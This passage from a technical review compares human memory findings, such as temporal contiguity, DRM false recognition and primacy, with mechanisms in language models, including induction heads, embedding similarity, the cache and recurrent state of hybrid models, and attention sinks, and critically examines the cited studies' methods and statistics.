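Most of the time constants were between 2 and 4 words. Mistry and colleagues contrast this with human contiguity, which extends over much longer stretches, and conclude that the models do not retrieve a broad temporal context. Their measurements agree quite well with those of Ji-An and colleagues, who had seen their own curves as resembling people's. A time constant of 3.1 means that the score is multiplied by 0.72 with each additional word, and CMR with a β of 0.7 multiplies it by 0.714. Both the models'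 attention and the exponential curve in CMR are too narrow to match people across long delays.

The two studies disagree about the words before the repeated one. Ji-An and colleagues saw raised scores for the words just before it, although lower than for those just after it. Mistry and colleagues found that scores fell gradually only at positive lags. In CMR's terms, the heads they studied would have a γ close to 0 and make no jump back in time.

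Mistry and colleagues also varied how strongly the position vectors contributed to the model's input. Stronger position vectors mostly raised the average induction score, and the vectors of nearby positions grew more alike during training. This supports the idea that similar position vectors produce the slope in these models. Yet the models predicted Wikipedia text about equally well even without position vectors, when far fewer heads, only six, peaked at lag +1.

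### From graded attention to a single peak

Different prompts may explain part of the mismatch between the attention curves and the output curves. Researchers measured attention while the model read a whole list for the second time, but measured output after repeating only one word. In CMR, this difference alone can create a backward slope. The table shows how strongly each word matches the temporal context when β is 0.7 and γ is 0, which means that CMR retrieves no earlier temporal context. It leaves out what remains of the state at the end of the list.

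| Second presentation | Lag −2 | Lag −1 | Lag 0 | Lag +1 | Lag +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 3 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | .49 | .35 |
| Words 1, 2 and 3 in order | 0 | .25 | .53 | .87 | .62 |

In the bottom row, word 1 is still in the temporal context and cues word 2, which is at lag −1 from word 3. A transformer could do something similar if a head's query contained traces of the last few words. There is some evidence that the previous word matters. Bajaj and colleagues' models could usually use it to pick out the right one of five episodes. Removing induction heads often disrupted this, although removing 50 or 100 random heads sometimes did too. The explanation can't apply to every model, because Mistry and colleagues repeated whole lists and still saw no backward slope.

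The softmax can account for much of the rest of the difference, because it magnifies the gaps between scores exponentially. In the example of CMR recall, the mixtures for the four remaining words were .41, .57, .71 and .51, and a multiplier of 5 gave the word at lag +1 a 48% chance. A multiplier of 50 raises that chance to 99.9%. Recall order then becomes almost strictly serial, although the underlying curve is as gradual as before.

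Attention heads apply a softmax to their raw scores, so a lead of 5 in the raw score means 148 times as much attention. In GPT-2 small's strongest induction head, the raw scores slope down from lag +1, but after the softmax the head attends mostly to the single word at that lag. Much of the human-like gradation is therefore lost before the head passes on any information. Ji-An and colleagues note that the raw scores differ in scale from human recall, and suggest that people's more moderate curves may reflect a compromise between predicting the next event and other uses of memory.

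The network's final step applies another softmax to the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the word at lag +1 and 10% to the word at lag −1, and this adds 6 to the first word's final score and 1 to the second's. Based on this head alone, the first word would be about 148 times as probable as the second.

A head can also attend to a word without making the model more likely to output it. The CMR distance uses only queries and keys, so it describes where a head attends, not what it does with the information. Other heads may also counteract its effect on the output. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* found signs of this when removing random heads raised the peak at lag +1. In Llama and base Mistral, removing induction heads made the models more likely to repeat the same word, as if heads that attend to lag 0 had gained influence.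 The paper treats the sharp output peak as specific to transformers rather than as a reproduction of human memory.

A lone peak at lag +1 is compatible with CMR. Salvatore and Zhang describe earlier work in which the best strategy for someone whose memory follows CMR is to start with the first word and move forward through the list, which lowers the risk of skipping a word. Only a small proportion of people recall lists this way, and they are among the best performers. But simple copying gives the same order, so the output peak doesn't establish that a model uses CMR's mechanism.

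A better test would use one prompt for both measurements. Researchers would record how much each head raises or lowers the output probability of the words at every lag, to find where the gradation is lost. They could then flatten a head's attention to all lags except +1 without removing the head. If the model predicted the list just as well, the human-like slope would be a by-product of how the head finds the next word. If it made more mistakes, particularly when the next word was hard to identify, the slope would have a function similar to the one it has in CMR's account of human recall.

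## False recognition inside the model: embeddings and the recurrent state

A prompted model can reject "sleep" after a list of sleep words by checking the list, which is still in its context. Researchers have also looked for false recognition without this check. One group judged words only by the similarity of their vectors. Another had models read a list, then deleted either the record that attention uses or the recurrent state.

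Psychologists distinguish verbatim memory, for exact wording, from gist memory, for general meaning. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022) note in *Hands-on false memories* that people forget the precise features of what they have memorised. *Semantic and episodic processes differently predict false memories in the DRM task* links false memories to how people extract the gist of what they study. Someone who remembers only "words about sleep" can't tell whether "sleep" was one of them, and so may falsely recognise it. A model that had lost the exact list but kept a summary of its meaning should make the same mistake.

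### Vector similarity as a recognition test

*The Geometry of Forgetting*, by the team that showed Qwen2.5-7B one DRM list at a time, tests embeddings. These are vectors from a network trained to give texts with related meanings similar vectors. The network, BGE-large, turns each word into 1,024 numbers, and the researchers compared words by

similarity(a, b) = a·b / (length of a × length of b)

This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

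The researchers encoded 24 published lists of 15 words, together with their lures. A word counted as "old" if its similarity to the studied words passed a threshold. They tried thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and chose 0.82, at which no unrelated word passed. At that threshold, 58.3% of the lures passed, and they compare this with a human rate of about 55%. They conclude that any system that stores related words close together will confuse them, and that human false memories may have the same cause.

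The table shows the similarities for four of the lists.

| Lure | Studied words | Lure's similarity | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleep | 1.000 | .821 | .672 |
| needle | 1.000 | .830 | .699 |
| rough | 1.000 | .819 | .693 |
| sweet | 1.000 | .835 | .700 |

The studied words all score 1.000, presumably because the program compared each test word with its closest match on the list, and a studied word matches itself. A threshold of 0.90 would accept every studied word and reject all four lures, although the paper calls the lures "geometrically indistinguishable from studied items". The system had an exact record of the list, but its threshold was too low to separate the two groups.

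As expected, the lures score higher than unrelated words, because BGE-large learned from large amounts of text which words have related meanings. The similarities show that it learned many of the associations that DRM lists are based on.

### How the threshold sets the rate

The four lures in the table have such similar values that a small change in the threshold has a large effect. All four pass at 0.81, three pass at 0.82 and none pass at 0.84. The researchers call 0.82 a convention and consider the full curve more informative than any single point on it. The sounder result is that, over a wide range of thresholds, more lures than unrelated words passed.

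Every threshold above 0.82 also rejects the unrelated words, so the researchers presumably chose the lowest one that did. That value depends on the highest-scoring unrelated word they tested. With more unrelated words, the threshold would probably have been higher and the lure rate lower. But Roediger and McDermott's participants called 11% of unrelated words old, and lowering the threshold to match that rate would also raise the lure rate.

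The human figure of 55% also seems to come from a recall test rather than a recognition test. It matches the rate at which people wrote down the lure in Roediger and McDermott's second experiment. On that experiment's recognition test, people accepted 72% of lures for lists followed by arithmetic and 81% for lists followed by recall. Using those rates, the gap between embeddings and people is 14 or 23 percentage points instead of 3.

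A rate of 58.3% means that 14 of the 24 lures passed. With so few lures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 76%. The researchers ran the test with five random seeds, but the repeats add no information because the network always gives a word the same vector. Their list-by-list table also gives a false-alarm rate of 0.583 for each of the four lists above, but a list with a single lure can only have a rate of 0 or 1. The rate for "rough" should be 0, because its score of .819 fails.

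Barman and colleagues repeated the test with a different score, the similarity between a word and the average vector of the list. BGE-large again accepted 14 of 24 lures, at a threshold of 0.864. The sweep they describe used steps of 0.01 and did not include that threshold, so the identical count only weakly confirms the first result. A smaller network, MiniLM, accepted 5 of 24 at a threshold of 0.82.

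Averaging the list does discard its exact wording. Suppose that any two of 15 studied words have a similarity of 0.70, and that the lure has a similarity of 0.75 to each of them. Then

studied word to average = √((1 + 14 × 0.70) / 15) ≈ 0.85

lure to average = 0.75 / 0.85 ≈ 0.88

The lure fits the average better than the studied words do, so any threshold that accepts all the studied words also accepts the lure. This is a simple mathematical version of gist memory.

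Barman and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If a lure's vector is close enough to a weighted average of the studied words' vectors, any threshold that comfortably accepts all the studied words must also accept the lure. They report that all 24 lures met this condition. But the threshold they used rejected ten of the lures, so the condition cannot have held for all 24 at that threshold. The proof also doesn't cover a score based on the closest match, because it assumes every word is compared with the same vector.

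### Predicting which words mislead people

A stronger test is whether embeddings can predict which words people falsely recognise. *False memories from nowhere* tested this with lists of invented words, using vectors that a program built from fragments of each word's spelling. The closer a word's vector was to those of the words on the studied list, the more often people said they recognised it, whether or not they had studied it.

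The norms published by Stadler and colleagues would allow the same analysis of the 24 DRM lists. A first test could be whether the ten lures that BGE-large rejected are also the ones people falsely recognise least often.

Cosine similarity may miss part of the human effect. Beato and Arndt (2021), in *Questioning the Role of Forward Associative Strength in False Memories*, distinguished how strongly the list words bring the lure to mind from how strongly the lure brings the list words to mind. Only the first was related to false recognition. The cosine similarity between "bed" and "sleep" is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent this difference.

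### Deleting one of a model's two records

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* tests complete language models that have both attention and recurrent layers. After reading a list, such a model holds two records of it, the attention cache (the stored keys and values) and the recurrent state. The researchers saved both records and then asked the model the question with both, with only the cache, or with only the recurrent state. The model processed the question itself normally.

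The researchers found that many programs ignore a restored recurrent state, without any error message, when the question is given as one block of tokens. The model then answers as if it had never read the list, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the state holds nothing. The researchers therefore checked for each model that restoring the state changed its output.

The false-memory test used lists of 8 to 10 words from published DRM lists, with questions such as "Was the exact word 'sleep' in the list?" Each run had 100 lists whose lure was missing, 100 unrelated lists for comparison and 100 lists that contained the word in question. The norms by Stadler and colleagues cover only 36 lists, so many of the 100 probably shared a theme.

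The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers. The researchers ran the two largest models once and the others three times.

| Model | State only: lures | State only: unrelated | State only: studied | Cache only: lures | Cache only: unrelated | Cache only: studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87 | 10 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 71 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89 | 1 | 93 | 1 | 0 | 86 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45 | 0 | 72 | 5 | 1 | 71 |
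| Falcon-H1-7B | 99 | 18 | 99 | 60 | 56 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29 | 1 | 48 | 29 | 20 | 100 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72 | 0 | 100 | 32 | 11 | 86 |

With both records in place, all six models rejected every lure and recognised at least 97% of the studied words. With only the recurrent state, they accepted many lures but few unrelated words. For Qwen3.5-4B, the difference in z between lures and unrelated words was 2.4, compared with 1.8 to 2.1 for Roediger and McDermott's participants. The difference between studied words and lures was 0.9 for this model and 0.2 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with slightly below zero for those participants and 0.7 for the 140 people in the later experiment. These results are much closer to human false recognition than those from prompted models with their full context.

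Falcon-H1-7B provides weaker evidence because it tended to answer "yes" to everything. With only the cache, it accepted 60% of lures and 56% of unrelated words, so the theme made little difference. With only the recurrent state, it accepted 99% of lures and 18% of unrelated words, but the researchers advise caution about this model.

With only the cache, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B rejected nearly all the lures, but the other three models accepted 29% to 60% of them. Falcon-H1-34B accepted 32% of lures and 11% of unrelated words, which suggests that the theme can affect answers through attention too. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-27B accepted few lures, but it also missed more than half of the studied words, so its low lure rate doesn't show better memory.

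### What the hit rates reveal

If a studied word was part of a themed list, the theme alone could have produced the "yes", so a high hit rate doesn't by itself show that the recurrent state has recorded the word. Miller and Wolford (1999) raised a related problem with human data. They suggested that people might use a more lenient criterion for words closely related to a list, so they included lists in which the lure replaced one of the related words. Answers to the same word can then be compared when it was present and when it was absent.

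For Qwen3.5-9B with only its recurrent state, the corresponding rates are 93% and 89%. If the lists were otherwise similar, including the word raised acceptance by only 4 percentage points, so the state would contain a lot of information about the theme and very little about that particular word.

### Words rebuilt from their parts

The same study also tested for another human error, the memory-conjunction error, in which a person combines parts of two studied items and falsely recognises the result. The models read lists of 8 to 12 words that included, for example, "sunflower" and "moonlight", and then had to say whether "sunlight" was on the list. Other lists contained the word itself, only one of its two parts, or neither part.

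These are the percentages of "yes" answers with only the recurrent state.

| Model | Both parts | First part only | Second part only | Neither part | Word itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 15 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 30 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 75 | 61 | 48 | 68 | 96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52 | 50 | 52 | 20 | 59 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 15 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 39 |

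In the first three models in the table, having both parts on the list had more effect than the two parts' separate effects would predict. If each part had an independent chance of causing a "yes", Qwen3.5-4B would accept about 22% of the combined words, Qwen3.5-9B 11% and Falcon-H1-3B 10%. The actual rates were 32%, 17% and 15%. The researchers infer that the recurrent state keeps parts of words but loses information about which parts belonged together.

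The effect is much smaller than the DRM effect, and results from two models don't support it. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 68% of words that shared no part with the list, and Qwen3.5-27B accepted words that shared one part as often as words that shared two. With both records intact, no model accepted more than 2% of the combined words.

The hit rates are also much lower than in the DRM test. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B recognised 53% of studied words, compared with 98% in the DRM test. The lists of compound words had no strong common theme, so theme probably accounted for many of the correct answers in the DRM test as well as the false ones. But 53% is still well above the 32% for words whose parts were on the list, so the state must keep some information about whole words.

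### Whether the deletion causes the errors

A hybrid model normally updates both records at every token. Deleting one puts the model in a condition it never encountered in training, which could cause some of its errors. The researchers acknowledge this problem and address it with an experiment in which they delete nothing.

In one experiment, a model read two texts, each with a small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a certain language. It then answered using the cache from one text and the recurrent state from the other. In at least 99% of cases, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B took the dictionary entry from the text that supplied the cache and the language from the text that supplied the state. The figure was 87% to 89% for Falcon-H1-7B and about 72% for Falcon-H1-34B.

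This is good evidence that the two records have different functions, but the researchers did not repeat the experiment with DRM lists or compound words. A model with an empty cache might also be more likely to answer "yes" to anything plausible. The results for unrelated words rule out a general bias toward "yes" in most of the models, but not a bias that applies only to words related to the list.

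The two records also depend on each other. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) copied the recurrent state from one prompt into another just before the last token. When the state was copied in one particular group of three layers, attention in 99% of cases retrieved the entry requested in the first prompt. The recurrent state can therefore determine what attention looks up. Deleting the state may have disrupted this lookup, which could be one reason Qwen3.5-4B recognised only 71% of studied words with its cache alone.

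### Does the recurrent state hold only gist?

The DRM results fit the distinction between verbatim and gist memory quite well. In Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B, the cache works like a verbatim record, while the recurrent state alone produces the errors expected of gist memory. When both are available, the cache prevents these errors. People have no comparable record of a list they can no longer see. Barman and colleagues add that people who try to check where a memory came from must rely on the same memory system that made the lure seem familiar.

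Other results show that the recurrent state holds more than gist. In the compound-word test, it weakly distinguished a studied word from a new combination of studied parts. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) found more direct evidence in other hybrid models. They also object to deleting a model's memory, and instead replace it with one that the same model formed while reading a similar text.

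In one story, a ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen. The model has to say where the ball is. The researchers replaced the memory in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with the memory from a version of the story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 2.7 on average. Swapping two places irrelevant to the question changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06. A summary such as "people in rooms" would be the same in both versions, so these layers must have stored who was where.

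The replacement had a similar but smaller effect in three other hybrids and no effect in three more. It shifted the odds but usually did not change the model's first choice. None of the seven hybrids was a Qwen3.5 or Falcon-H1 model, so the state may hold more specific information in some hybrids than in others.

Attention also clearly helps with questions whose answers do not appear word for word in the text. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on questions about long texts, again limiting it to either attention or the recurrent state. With attention alone, the model kept 46% of its normal accuracy on these questions and, as expected, more (63%) when the answer did appear word for word. With the recurrent state alone, overall accuracy fell from 30.2% to 5.1%, so a memory for gist was of little use for most of the questions.

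The DRM results also don't establish that gist is the right explanation for people. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* describes another account, in which studying "bed" and "tired" activates "sleep", and the person later fails to recognise where that activation came from. A recurrent state could likewise contain a blend of the studied meanings or a trace of the word "sleep". Either would lead the model to answer "yes".

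The recurrent state's poor memory for exact items may partly result from training. In nearly every test, the hybrids in the DRM study could not look up a single dictionary entry using only this state. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) found that retrieval in older hybrids fell to zero without attention. Yet purely recurrent models can recall some specific items, even though their state is also fixed in size. A hybrid can use attention for exact recall, so training does less to develop that ability in its recurrent layers. When Lee and colleagues added a training objective that blocked attention to the earlier text, the model became substantially better at answering from its recurrent state alone.

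## Training networks from scratch on memory tasks

Lee and colleagues made a hybrid model better at answering from its recurrent state by adding a training objective, so what a model remembers depends partly on what its training required. This idea is hard to test on language models that are already trained, because researchers don't know how often using the beginning, middle or end of a passage helped the model during training. When researchers train a network from scratch on a memory task, they choose both the architecture and what the task requires, and can change one while keeping the other fixed.

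### Free recall, running span and both together

Salvatore and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B in this way, starting from random weights. They trained the models for 25 passes through 100,000 lists, each with 64 randomly chosen nouns.

In the free-recall task, the network had to produce all 64 words in any order, so every position mattered equally. In the running-span task, it had to produce only the last n words, and a cue after the list indicated n, which was chosen at random from 1 to 7. If each value of n is equally common, the network needs the last word on every trial, the fourth from the end on four trials in seven, and the seventh from the end on one in seven. It never needs the first 57 words. In the joint task, the network gave the running-span answer and then recalled the whole list.

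After free-recall training, all three networks recalled almost every word. They tended to start with the first word and continue in list order. Running-span training produced recency. Joint training produced a U-shaped accuracy curve in the two GPT-2 networks. Llama still recalled nearly every word after joint training, but it now started from both ends of the list.

The recency is unsurprising because the running-span task rewards the network for it. In the joint task, it may also arise simply because the network has already written some of the last words in its running-span answer before it recalls the whole list, so its context contains them twice.

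Salvatore and colleagues attribute Llama's flatter curve to greater model complexity. Size alone is a doubtful explanation, because GPT-2 Large still showed the U-shape with about 0.8 billion parameters, which is much closer to Llama's 1.2 billion than to GPT-2 Small's 0.1 billion. Llama also differs from GPT-2 in other ways, including how it represents position.

### Where recall begins and how accurate it is

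After free-recall training, primacy appeared only as a tendency to start with the first word, since accuracy was close to perfect at every position. In Murdock's experiment, by contrast, people were more likely to recall the first few words than words in the middle of the list.

Even the preference for starting at the beginning may be smaller than it looks. The researchers trained the networks on ten random orderings of each answer, to avoid favouring any order. A network that learned to predict these answers perfectly would give each of the 64 words a 1.6% chance of coming first. If a network instead gave the first word 2% and each of the others slightly less than 1.6%, and the software always picked the most probable word, recall would start with the first word on every list.

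A different task provides better evidence of primacy in accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues showed the networks a list of 64 symbols, then a short run of symbols from somewhere in it, and asked for the symbols that came next, so the networks could not choose where to begin. When the questions came evenly from the whole list, or mostly from its end, the networks performed close to their maximum. When each trial combined one question of each kind, accuracy across list positions formed a clear U-shape for both GPT-2 networks and a much shallower one for Llama.

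Extra practice can't explain the advantage of the early symbols in this task, because fewer runs lead to questions about the earliest symbols than about those in the middle. The researchers chose the starting point of each run at random, and the very first symbols can appear only in the cue.

The researchers gave the free-recall task to two other kinds of network to test whether the architecture contributes to primacy. A recurrent network recalled the beginning of the list almost perfectly and usually started there. T5, a transformer that reads the list without causal masking, was about equally accurate at every position and about equally likely to start from any of them, as expected from training on shuffled answers.

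Salvatore and colleagues conclude that primacy requires both a task that places equal demand on all parts of the list and a network that processes the list in order. The comparison with T5 supports this, but T5 also differs from GPT-2 in using one part of the network to read the list and another to write the answer. Removing the causal mask from an otherwise identical network would be a cleaner test.

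### How causal masking favours early words

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in small networks and explained the result mathematically. Their argument is easiest to follow with four words and the simplest form of attention, in which each word attends equally to itself and every word before it.

After one layer, the vector for word 4 is an even mixture of all four words. In the next layer, it becomes the average of four vectors that are themselves mixtures. Word 1 makes up all of the first vector, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its share is

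(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 ≈ 0.52

Word 4 appears only in its own vector, so its share is (1/4)/4, or about 0.06. The table continues the calculation and shows each word's contribution to the final vector for word 4, which the network uses to predict what comes next.

| Network | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
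| Three layers | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Three layers, each keeping half of the old vector | 38% | 22% | 16% | 24% |

Wu and colleagues prove that the first word's share approaches 100% as layers are added, even when attention is unequal, provided the network's weights stay within certain bounds. The proof depends on the softmax, which never gives an available word a weight of exactly zero, so every word passes on some of the first word's content.

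Real transformers don't reach this extreme, partly because each layer adds its output to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. These residual connections preserve the latest word's influence, as the bottom row shows, so influence across positions forms a U-shape. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each layer preserves and closely predicted each position's influence in 30 combinations of model and text. If every layer preserved the same fixed proportion, the first word would still dominate after enough layers.

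*Lost in the Middle at Birth* reports this U-shape in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights. Over 2,048 tokens, the most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one, and after pretraining the ratio was about 1,000. Influence here means how strongly a small change at a position affects the final vector, not how accurately the model can recall what was there. Salvatore and colleagues' GPT-2 networks had both causal masking and residual connections, yet free-recall training made them almost perfectly accurate over 64 words, so at that length, training that demands recall from every position equally can evidently overcome the architectural bias.

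Wu and colleagues also show that how accuracy varies with position depends on training. Their networks read eight labelled items, then had to label one more. When the relevant item was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favoured earlier items more, but accuracy was not U-shaped. When it was always first or last in training, networks with information about position developed the U-shape. Networks with causal masking and no other information about position learned to favour only the beginning. Networks without a mask did not show this preference, which is more direct evidence for the role of masking than the comparison with T5.

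### Attention sinks

Trained transformers often have attention heads that give most of their attention to the first token, even if it carries little meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. To measure sinks, Salvatore and colleagues adapted a score from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). For one head and the token at position k in a text of T tokens,

α(k) = (1 / (T − k + 1)) × Σ A(i,k), summed over i from k to T

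Here A(i,k) is the share of token i's attention that goes to token k, so α(k) is the average share token k receives from the tokens that can attend to it. If four tokens give the first one 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of their attention, its score is 0.85. If each token in a free-recall list of 66 tokens, including the start and end markers, spread its attention equally over the tokens it can attend to, the first token would score only about 0.07.

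A head counts as having a sink if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The 2024 work prefers 0.3 but notes that there is no principled way to find the best value. Salvatore and colleagues used 0.8, which picks out only very strong sinks.

Attention sinks probably arise because softmax weights must add up to 1. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that a head with no good match still has to put its attention somewhere, and every later token can attend to the first one. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes this view and an alternative, in which the model uses the sink to store information for later.

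### Disrupting the layers that contain sinks

Salvatore and colleagues disrupted attention in the layers that contained sinks, using dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero. In the free-recall task, accuracy fell most at the beginning of the list but also fell elsewhere. After joint training, both GPT-2 networks lost their U-shaped accuracy curve and recalled less at every position, while Llama lost accuracy only near the beginning. Running-span performance did not change significantly in any network.

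The researchers conclude that sinks support primacy and recall over the whole list, but not recall of the last few words. The experiment's main weakness is that it disrupted entire layers. A layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 heads, so disrupting it because of a sink in one head could also affect 11 heads with other functions. Disrupting the same number of layers without strong sinks would have shown how much of the damage was specific to sinks.

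The running-span result is only weak evidence, because that task requires recalling at most seven words from the end of the list. A damaged network might still do that while failing to recall 64 words. The researchers also trained a separate network for each task, and the disrupted layers may have had different functions in each.

In another experiment on GPT-2 Small, the researchers found that disrupting attention to a position in the middle of the list impaired recall only there and at neighbouring positions, while disrupting attention to the first token impaired recall throughout the list. This suggests that the first token has a special role, although the two disruptions were probably of very different sizes. If an attention head gives 80% of its attention to one token and 1% to another, disrupting the 80% is a much larger change.

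The first token in these inputs marks the start of the list. Because of causal masking, its vector contains nothing about the words that follow, so the network can't be retrieving them from this attention sink. The sink may instead limit the effect of heads that aren't needed. Without it, their attention could spread to irrelevant words and interfere with recall throughout the list.

The effect also varied between tasks and models. With the symbol lists, disrupting sinks reduced GPT-2's accuracy when the questions came evenly from the whole list, but had no significant effect on Llama's. Primacy can also occur without this kind of sink, as the recurrent network shows.

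Other studies suggest that models learn to depend on attention sinks without needing them. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites evidence that weakening the sink in a trained model can substantially harm its performance, especially on long texts. But *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) cites studies in which eliminating sinks improved results on long texts. One way to eliminate them is to add a gate that lets a head output nothing, so it doesn't have to put unused attention anywhere. The harm from weakening a sink therefore doesn't show that a network trained without one would remember less.

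### The best order for human recall

Starting at the beginning can also be a good strategy for people, even though they have no causal mask. Zhang, Griffiths and Norman derived that the best strategy under CMR is to start with the first word and move forward. Salvatore and Zhang explain that this makes recall harder at first, because the context at the end of the list is a much better cue for the last words than for the first.

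The benefit comes later, in moving from one word to the next. In the earlier five-word example, when γ is 0, only a word's own entry acts as a cue, and word 3 cues only words 4 and 5. No value of γ makes it cue only words 1 and 2, so someone who starts at the end has no equally reliable way to work backwards through the list.

Salvatore and Zhang trained a recurrent network with an attention mechanism to recall as many words as possible from a list. The network gained one point for each correct word, lost one for each wrong word and lost half a point for each repetition, regardless of the order of recall. By the end of training, it almost always started with the first word on the list and moved forward one word at a time, which is also the best strategy in the CMR model.

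Partly trained versions of the network were more like the average person. They showed recency and some backward moves through the list, as did the average results of 171 people who studied 16-word lists. Both patterns faded as the network improved. A network can therefore resemble average human recall because it hasn't yet learned the task well, so the resemblance is little evidence that its memory works in the same way.

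The size of the network's state also affected how it recalled the start of the list. With 128 numbers in the state, the network's attention favoured the last studied item even while it was recalling the first. Salvatore and Zhang infer that the network had kept the start of the list in its state, so it did not need attention to retrieve it.

### Networks that find different strategies

Networks can also learn forward recall without a drifting context. Li, Jensen and Mattar (2024), in *A neural network model trained on free recall*, trained a recurrent network on lists of eight items drawn from a set of 50. The network had a separate memory that stored its state after each item. Between study and recall, they replaced the current state with random values, so the network had to retrieve the items from this memory.

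On average, the trained networks strongly favoured forward recall. Their internal state followed almost the same path for every list, unlike the temporal context in CMR, and mainly recorded each item's position in the list. During recall, the network retraced this path and retrieved the item stored at each step. Li and colleagues compare this to the memory palace technique, in which a person imagines placing items along a familiar route, then mentally retraces it to recall them.

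The researchers also trained 100 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy ranged from about 70% to nearly 100%, and networks that recalled more consistently in forward order were more accurate. Training that gave more weight to later rewards, and so encouraged recall of the entire list, produced more forward recall. People also tend to start at the beginning when trying to recall a whole list, and near the end when asked for only a few items.

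In *Modeling Multiplicity of Strategies in Free Recall with Neural Networks* (2024), Li, Jensen and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of several levels of noise, which they added to the network's state before recall. One group of networks mostly recalled forwards using a code for position, while the other mostly recalled backwards and relied more on the identity of recent items, as CMR does. More noise made the forward strategy more common, presumably because it removed the information about the last items that makes it easy to start at the end.

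The journal version, *A neural network model of free recall learns multiple memory strategies* (2026), distinguishes three strategies, because some networks with a context like that in CMR also favour forward recall. The researchers found people whose order of recall matched each strategy, but they chose these people because they resembled the networks. The matches show that the same patterns occur in people, but not what produces them. The researchers note that forward recall could come from either a position code or a temporal context.

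The strategy also depended on the input. When the researchers added a slowly changing signal to each item, like a gradual change in the surroundings, fewer networks learned the position code. When some items shared features, networks tended to recall similar items together and relied less on list order. The original lists had neither the signal nor the shared features, which may have made a position code unusually useful.

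### What this implies for pretrained models

Training GPT-2 jointly on free recall and running span is enough to produce a U-shaped curve, but a pretrained model could have one for other reasons. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that other combinations of tasks might also produce it. Ordinary text probably creates similar demands, since the next word often depends on the last few words and sometimes on a name from several pages earlier. But researchers don't know how common each kind of dependence is, and inferring this from a model's U-shaped curve would assume the explanation they are trying to test.

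Training demands also can't fully explain the curves of finished models. Putting the question before a list of random identifiers removed GPT-3.5-Turbo's dip in the middle without any change to its training. The training experiments used lists of a fixed length, whereas users give finished models texts of widely varying lengths, some longer than most training texts.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports an experiment that varied which positions in a text counted towards the training objective in ordinary language-model training. When these included positions near the start, where the model has little earlier text to use, the proportion of heads with sinks stayed stable regardless of the maximum text length. When only positions with a lot of earlier text counted, the proportion collapsed.

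They conclude that sinks mainly help models make predictions from nearby words by letting heads reduce the influence of distant ones. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that sinks develop to support recall over a whole list, because training only on long contexts should then have preserved them. Testing recall at each position in the same models would show whether primacy disappears along with the sinks.

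## When a human-like curve does not show a shared mechanism

Networks trained from scratch can develop a U-shaped curve because of causal masking, the demands of their training task, or both. Neither is a standard explanation of the curve in people. A model that produces the same curve as people therefore doesn't necessarily share the mechanism psychologists use to explain it, unless nothing else could have produced the curve.

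*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* acknowledges that its own human-like results do not show a shared mechanism. It cites John Anderson (1978) and Douglas Hintzman (1988) as evidence that theories with incompatible assumptions can produce the same memory data. Their own theories are an example. Anderson's relies on spreading activation and Hintzman's on global matching, but both predict more errors as fan, the number of facts linked to a concept, rises. Distinguishing the two theories requires separate scores for hits and false alarms.

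### How one theory can imitate another

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, proved a general result of this kind. Psychologists were then debating whether people store a remembered scene as something like a picture or as a set of abstract statements. Anderson divided a mental process into three parts: an encoding E that turns a stimulus into an internal representation, a transformation T that changes the representation, and a decoding D that turns the changed representation into a response.

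Suppose a rival theory uses a different kind of representation, and a function f translates each state in the original theory into a state in the rival without losing any distinctions. The rival can then use

T* = f · T · f⁻¹

D* = D · f⁻¹

where the rightmost operation comes first. The rival's transformation amounts to translating back, doing what the original would have done, and translating forward again. It gives the same response to every stimulus. It also passes through a matching state at every step, so it predicts the same reaction times, provided that each of its steps takes as long as the original's.

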